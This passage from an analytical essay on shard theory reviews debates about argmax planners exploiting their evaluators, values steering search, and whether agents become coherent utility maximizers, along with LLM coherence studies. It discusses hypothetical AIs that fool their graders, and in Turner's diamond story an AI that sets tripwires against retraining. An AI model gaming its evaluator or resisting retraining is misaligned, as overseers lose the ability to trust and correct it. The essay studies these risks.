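The result is completely different if one worthless plan exploits the evaluator and receives a score of ten million. Any search that includes this plan will choose it, because the highest score among a million ordinary plans is only about seven. If one plan in a billion has this effect, someone who considers three random plans has a 3 in a billion chance of meeting one. With a million plans the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and an argmax planner is certain to meet one. Turner's argument therefore depends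 much more on plans that exploit the evaluator than on ordinary noise. It requires that such plans exist for any evaluator we could build and that the search reaches them.

In one of Turner's examples for the first point, enhanced humans spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce, and their conclusion is its score. One possible plan is a sequence of actions that impairs their minds and makes them write down a huge number. Wei Dai, who commented on the essays, would spend the first 4,999 years on careful self-improvement and then, if still unsure, return an error code without looking at the plan. Turner replied that any evaluator that isn't perfectly robust gets hacked. That seems too quick, since an evaluator can't be fooled by a plan it refuses to read, although an evaluator that refuses nearly every plan is not much use.

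A statistical remedy is to distrust very high scores, using prior estimates of how good plans tend to be and how large the errors are. But a wide enough search will also find the places where those estimates are wrong. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that doesn't help much here because the planner can tailor the plan to fool the checker. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

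### Values that steer the search

Whether an agent finds such plans depends on how it searches. Turner proposes an agent whose values steer its search, but which doesn't search for whatever would excite those values most. A person who values candy might have thousands of small learned rules. One makes them grab candy in view, another makes getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry and could get some, and another makes them salivate on hearing the word. If we deleted the salivation rule, the person would still value candy. Turner calls "maximize my candy-value" a type error, because a bundle of influences on decisions need not contain any quantity to maximize. A search for whatever makes the person's candy neurons fire fastest would probably find some bizarre stimulus with no candy in it.

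Turner then appeals to reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own values and decision process. Choosing what to think about next is a decision, so the agent's values influence it. An AI that cares about diamonds can predict that improving its synthesis methods will produce more of them. It can also predict that if it searches through plans for simulating manipulative superintelligences, a simulated superintelligence might talk it into something useless, so it never starts that search. Such an agent may choose a bad plan by accident, but it tries to avoid fooling itself for the same reason people do.

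Dai doubted that this is enough, because humans also reflect and still regularly fall for cults and crazy ideologies, some of which come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody had designed the idea to win converts, but conceded that dangerous thoughts may be more common than the essays had assumed.

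The third essay includes preliminary pseudocode for an agent of this kind:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences and let the diamond-shard score them.
2. Have the world model propose five changes to the plan.
3. Predict the consequences of each change, and accept it if the diamond-shard's score goes up.
4. Repeat until no proposed change helps, then execute the plan, which may itself involve running a different kind of search.

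This agent examines only a tiny fraction of possible plans, but Rohin Shah thought it looked like a standard goal-directed planner. He asked why the loop wasn't a grader-optimizer, since its only function is to raise the diamond-shard's score. Turner answered that the difference lies partly in what the agent has learned to propose. If training strengthened whatever led to diamonds, the agent will propose ways to make diamonds, but if it strengthened whatever made a diamond-evaluator return high numbers, the agent will also propose studying the evaluator for weaknesses. This is plausible, but it makes safety depend on the agent's training history, which the essays leave out when they compare the two designs. Turner admitted he was somewhat confused about the exact boundary, and Shah never got a definition of a grader-optimizer that excluded the pseudocode but included the approval-seeking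 designs Turner wanted to rule out.

The pseudocode also shows that an agent can have a fixed utility function without argmax planning. The agent's diamond-shard scores the predicted consequences of every plan in the same way, so apart from its limited search the agent is close to an expected utility maximizer. Turner says the code leaves a lot out. But a full shard agent would fail to be a utility maximizer because it has many shards that activate depending on context, not because its search is limited.

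### Slightly wrong values

Shah agreed that the argument matters for any AI that explicitly searches a large space of plans, but objected that the alternative has a corresponding problem. A capable AI selects its plans strongly for something, and the results may be bad if that something is slightly off. An agent may trick its evaluator, and an agent with instilled values may not have the ones we wanted. For example, instead of value-child, the mother might get a boy who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones will reward the pictures, and may instil a value for those.

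Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. If one diamond fanatic prefers pink stones and another prefers white, superintelligent versions of both will make diamonds, whereas an AI that wants high diamond-evaluations will not. Turner also argued that the two designs are not equally demanding, because an AI that truly cares about diamonds makes them, but a grader-optimizer can fail even when its evaluator was built with diamonds in mind and its motivation is exactly as intended. This is convincing for small variations like the salivation rule, but it doesn't help with a value for pictures, which is a different target. Shah added that an evaluator need not be perfect either, as long as the particular agent can't exploit its errors. An evaluator can also represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give higher ratings to plans that help resolve it,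 while someone instilling values must decide beforehand which to reward.

Shah also denied that considering only two or three plans is safer in itself. The plans are not random, so their safety depends on how the agent generated them. If an agent unconsciously narrows a million possibilities down to three, considering those three can be as error-prone as considering the whole million. Shah thought it would help for a while if an agent considered only plans much like those people have already tried, but eventually we will want new ones.

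Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked who decides what counts as being fooled. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may not be what the programmer had in mind. Where their understandings differ, the programmer sees the agent exploiting a loophole, but the agent sees a clever way to make lots of diamonds. Reflection protects the agent only from what it would itself consider a mistake, so its conflict with the programmer remains. We overlook that conflict only because the story leaves out the programmer.

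After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a note saying that grader-optimization means making the evaluator's output the main or only thing the agent optimizes. The note clarifies what he is criticizing but doesn't answer Byrnes's point. Turner partly answers it in another exchange, where he says that a child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte isn't searching for the plans on which their tastes differ most, whereas evaluation-child does search for his mother's errors. This difference is real, but Turner concedes that an AI that values paperclips will choose plans that are systematically bad for people, even though it isn't searching for plans on which its values and theirs differ either.

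### Whether argmax would win a competition

Dai also raised the practical worry that if one developer builds an AI that approximates argmax and another builds one that doesn't, the second AI will lose when the two compete on equal terms, for example economically. Turner thinks the argmax planner would be the one at a disadvantage, because it spends effort finding the plans most likely to corrupt its judgement and then more effort protecting itself from them. A sensible agent doesn't look for those plans.

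This is clearly right against literal argmax, but Dai's worry also covers approximations, where it has some force. With ordinary noise, as in the example above, wider search keeps finding better plans, so competition should favour agents that search widely and can cope with the occasional trick. Another commenter pointed out that limits on computing time will make an agent skip many plans, but not the harmful ones in particular. And a plan that is disastrous by the programmer's standards may not put the agent at a disadvantage in the competition.

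### Advice to designers and predictions about training

The essays mainly advise against trying to build agents that want high evaluations or that search all plans for the best score. They support this advice fairly well for proposals in which an AI's final motive is the approval of a real or idealized overseer, since even complete success would produce evaluation-child. They give less support for the claim that aiming for value-child would go better, because the comparison assumes that the mother can produce him.

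In reply to Shah, Turner also predicted that "we thankfully won't get" grader-optimizers. The essays don't establish this, because they start from agents that already have one motivation or the other, and *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* explicitly sets aside the use of grades in training. The prediction depends on Turner's separate argument about reward. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 are some evidence against it, because a model whose honesty depends on what it believes its grader wants is close to evaluation-child, although nothing suggests that o3 searched a vast space of plans.

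The argument from reflection implies that an agent which cares about diamonds and understands the optimizer's curse will choose to give up exhaustive search. But this applies only to agents that care about something besides a plan's score. As Shah noted, AIXI would gain nothing, by its own standards, if it stopped searching for the plan with the most reward.

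## Whether inconsistent values become a utility function under reflection

An agent that never searches for the highest-scoring plan can still end up with a single utility function. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that different influences can guide behaviour at different times and the behaviour can still be coherent overall. Training might well reinforce a habit of thinking about coherence to avoid giving up resources for nothing. An AI with that habit would act much like an expected utility maximizer, and we could predict little about its behaviour from knowing that it consisted of shards.

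### Pope's doubts

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a version of this objection to Pope in 2023. Filan is vegan and turns down meat on principle, not because of its taste. Pope suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which pushes them to apply the same moral principles to humans and animals. Filan wondered whether a preference that can bring a person's diet into line with their ethics could bring everything else into line too.

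Pope said he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them all, but now thinks this would take far too much computation. Shards activate in particular contexts, so reaching a settlement between them requires predicting which contexts the agent will meet and weighting each shard accordingly. The number of possible contexts probably grows exponentially with the number of features that distinguish them. For example, thirty yes-or-no features define about a billion contexts. If the agent predicts wrongly, it gets the weights wrong as well.

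This is a good reason not to expect an agent to settle all its conflicts in advance. But it could resolve them one at a time, starting with the most damaging. It would then become coherent in the situations it often meets and stay inconsistent in unusual ones.

Pope also argues that having a function to optimize may mean very little. Researchers can replace a neural network with an optimizer that minimizes an explicit "energy function" and behaves identically. That function isn't about the world, and we can learn no more from it about what the network values than we can from the network's weights. This is Shah's point about the twitching robot again, and it doesn't show that reflection would produce only uninformative functions. Pope expects any utility function extracted from a human brain to be extremely complicated, and nothing like maximizing money. That is probably true, but an AI with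 a complicated utility function could have as much use for power and resources as one with a simple utility function.

### Dogs and diamonds

Wei Dai asked whether a shard-based agent would eventually turn into something like an expected utility maximizer, either because its shards reach a compromise or because some of them overpower the rest. Turner conceded that a wide range of such minds will end up as expected utility optimizers, but called this a mild claim. In his view, an agent adopts a utility function to measure how well it serves the values it already has.

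His example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. The dog-shard makes it daydream at work about dogs, so over time it gets fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could. Daydreaming is therefore a dominated strategy by the agent's own standards, and given enough time and ability to modify itself, the agent will want to stop.

Suppose the agent has ten hours and loses two to switching back and forth, which leaves four for dogs and four for diamonds. A schedule of five and five is better for both shards. Six hours for dogs and four for diamonds also beats the original, because dogs gain two hours and diamonds lose none, but neither new schedule beats the other.

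Avoiding waste therefore does not settle which values win. Let x be the hours for dogs and y the hours for diamonds. An agent that maximizes

w · ln x + (1 − w) · ln y, where x + y = 10,

spends 10w hours on dogs. It chooses five and five if w is 0.5, and six and four if w is 0.6, and it is perfectly coherent either way. A bargaining rule could fix w. John Nash's rule, for instance, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the original schedule, and picks five and five. But coherence doesn't require the agent to use that rule.

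Turner expects the agent's existing values to rule out some utility functions. With w at 0.6, maximizing the weighted sum w · x + (1 − w) · y would give all ten hours to dogs, so the diamond-shard would bid against adopting that function. Turner argues that the agent would likewise reject any function if it could foresee that maximizing that function would fill the universe with tiny, degenerate imitations of dogs and diamonds.

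Dai asked three further questions. Could the shards choose a bad function by mistake, since individual shards may not be very smart or rational? Could the function suit the AI but not us, unless its shards matched ours in relative strength as well as in kind? Could competition force shard-based AIs to become optimizers before they were ready, or to build riskier AIs that compete better? The second question matters because, as the numbers above show, an AI that cared about exactly the same things as its owner could still settle on a w that the owner would reject.

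### The diamond-making AI

Turner worked through a longer example in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. The goal deliberately leaves out human values, so the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. The trainers reward the AI for approaching diamonds, penalize it for approaching other objects, and put a diamond at the end of harder and harder tasks. They also offer it gambles, penalizing it for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. Since the gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, this pushes the AI towards maximizing the expected number of diamonds.

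By the time the AI can reflect, it has many shards. The shard for acquiring diamonds is active in most situations, while the shard for seeing diamonds is active only when some are nearby. Others steer towards power, reward, games and human approval. The AI learns roughly how its shards work because it needs to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. Unless they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they will leave the house without eating any. The AI also foresees that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds, and tries to prevent this, for example by setting tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself.

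Turner calls the next step a values handshake. The shard for seeing diamonds sometimes makes the AI look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones later would satisfy both this shard and the shard for acquiring diamonds at least as well. The AI removes such conflicts and ends up with a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". So shard theory's most detailed success story ends with a utility maximizer in the strong sense. But the AI's utility function also covers things like power and games, and in December 2022 Turner added a note that the AI is not a diamond maximizer. He thinks it would be extremely hard to train an agent that ends up, after reflection, optimizing a single simple quantity.

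Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the outcome depends heavily on how reflection resolves conflicts. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or to care about everyone as little as they now care about distant people. People also don't always follow their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Soares saw no argument that the AI would settle on diamonds after reflecting.

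Turner replied that an AI that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result won't adopt a utility function that produces none. He also distinguished two kinds of conflict. Shards for diamonds and for staples compete for materials and energy, which they can divide, perhaps by using different comets. A shard for hostility to outsiders directly opposes a shard for kindness, and the other shards may remove the hostile one. Turner agreed that to survive, a shard must be both strong and active across many situations, including during reflection.

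This answers Soares only if diamonds still dominate the AI's decisions when it reflects, which is much of what Soares doubts. Turner himself called the worry live and legitimate. Another commenter thought the final utility function would come mostly from the few shards involved in the reflection itself, such as an interest in science or power. The commenter has an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it, but doesn't expect to conclude on reflection that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. An AI's trained interest in diamonds, or in people, might be the same kind of urge.

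### From shards to agents

Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory includes the thesis that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in all contexts, will gain control. For example, when a health-shard keeps a shopper out of the sweets aisle, the sweets-shard gets no reinforcement. In Chan's toy model, each shard has a number, and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to e raised to its number. If two shards have equal numbers, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises the health-shard's number by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the agent follows the health-shard 95% of the time.

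If this is right, shard theory itself implies a drift towards utility maximization, the model of agency it was meant to replace. Chan also expects agency to increase but isn't sure whether some shards would defeat the others or merge with them. The drift may be slow in people, as Udell's example of the binge drinker suggests. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against* suspected that humans are a poor guide because they resemble young AI systems, in which planning still serves the shards. As an AI matures, it would identify its values, make them explicit and combine them into one utility function.

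Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complained that shard theorists were so determined to rebut the idea of a utility maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question: how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Ngo would prefer to study how simple habits combine into increasingly goal-directed parts. For instance, ordinary concern for other people can grow into a utilitarian outlook that governs many decisions. Another critic said that shard theory starts with reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how one develops into the other.

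Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He pointed to the diamond story and the exchange with Dai as attempts to fill it, but admitted that he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. He had also come to think that theoretical progress mattered less than checking whether real networks develop several situational shards at all, and he turned to experiments such as the maze study.

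### How strong the pressure is

Turner and his critics mostly agree that agents will want to avoid dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that this commits them to a utility function. He rejects the coherence argument's first premise because no theorem establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

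Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so it can't be an expected utility maximizer.

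The dogs-and-diamonds agent could have preferential gaps if it ranked one schedule above another only when neither shard was worse off. It would then have no preference between five hours for each and seven hours for dogs with three for diamonds. It might swap the first schedule for the second, and then swap again to get five for dogs and four for diamonds, which is worse than where it began. Thornley's remedy is for the agent to follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent would then refuse the second swap and keep the second schedule, avoiding the loss without deciding how many dog hours a diamond hour is worth.

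He shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. So the wish to avoid waste gives shards a reason to stop wasting hours but not to agree on a single utility function, which is less than Turner conceded to Dai. Dai also argued, on practical grounds, that a single function would guarantee that the shards never got in each other's way again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier to merge with other agents. The policy helps less when an agent's preferences reverse. The person who wants to swap back to the $500 when it comes due can avoid the loss only by overriding what they want that day.

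Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, claims only that there is a force towards coherence, and that it probably makes agents more goal-directed. The force can act through an agent that corrects itself, through the people or processes that create the agent, or through competition. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. If the program wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

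Grace expects such corrections to be small. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't inconsistent, so it has no internal pressure to change. The same would be true of a shard-based AI that endorsed the way its values vary with context. Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent.

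### Measurements on language models

Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, so that a utility function can represent them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

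P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with scale. Cycles like the one over apples, bananas and cherries fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25% of the time. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

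These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models are mere bundles of unrelated reflexes. But the models could answer only "A" or "B", so a preferential gap would look much like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between $1,000 now and another sum after up to 60 months. They found that hyperbolic discounting, which can produce the reversal in the $500 example, fits larger models better, but they didn't test for reversals.

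Later work both repeats and qualifies the finding. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predict an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven newer models, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the wording of outcomes step by step and finds that models are less coherent than earlier work suggested, and that reasoning matters more for coherence than model size does. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests trade-offs between moral values, has the most awkward result for Mazeika and colleagues. Most sets of choices gave weak or unstable orderings, and pooling a model's answers produced a transitive ranking that matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can thus create an order that the model doesn't follow in any particular context, which matters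 here because shard theory is about context-dependent behaviour.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure whether a model makes the same mistake each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

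The team sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence rose as the reasoning got longer. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer descending a simple mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

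Two LessWrong posts dispute the study's conclusions. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is not the ordinary one, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't settle the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning usually means a harder question. They partly address this by comparing answers to the same question, and find more error-incoherence in the longer ones at similar accuracy. They also say that their tasks had no meaningful flaws in what training rewarded, and worry that bias would come to dominate if there were such flaws. The study therefore provides little evidence about an AI that has consistently learned the wrong goal.

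The two studies don't conflict, because they measure different things. A model that prefers x to y in 70% of samples, y to z in 70% and x to z in 80% has a transitive ranking on average, although its answers keep changing. Mazeika and colleagues treat that variation as noise around a utility, and Hägele and colleagues measure this kind of variation in a model's mistakes. Conversely, a model that always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x never changes its answers, but no utility function fits them. Neither experiment tests Turner's prediction about reflection, since neither involves showing a model its own inconsistencies and letting it decide what to change.
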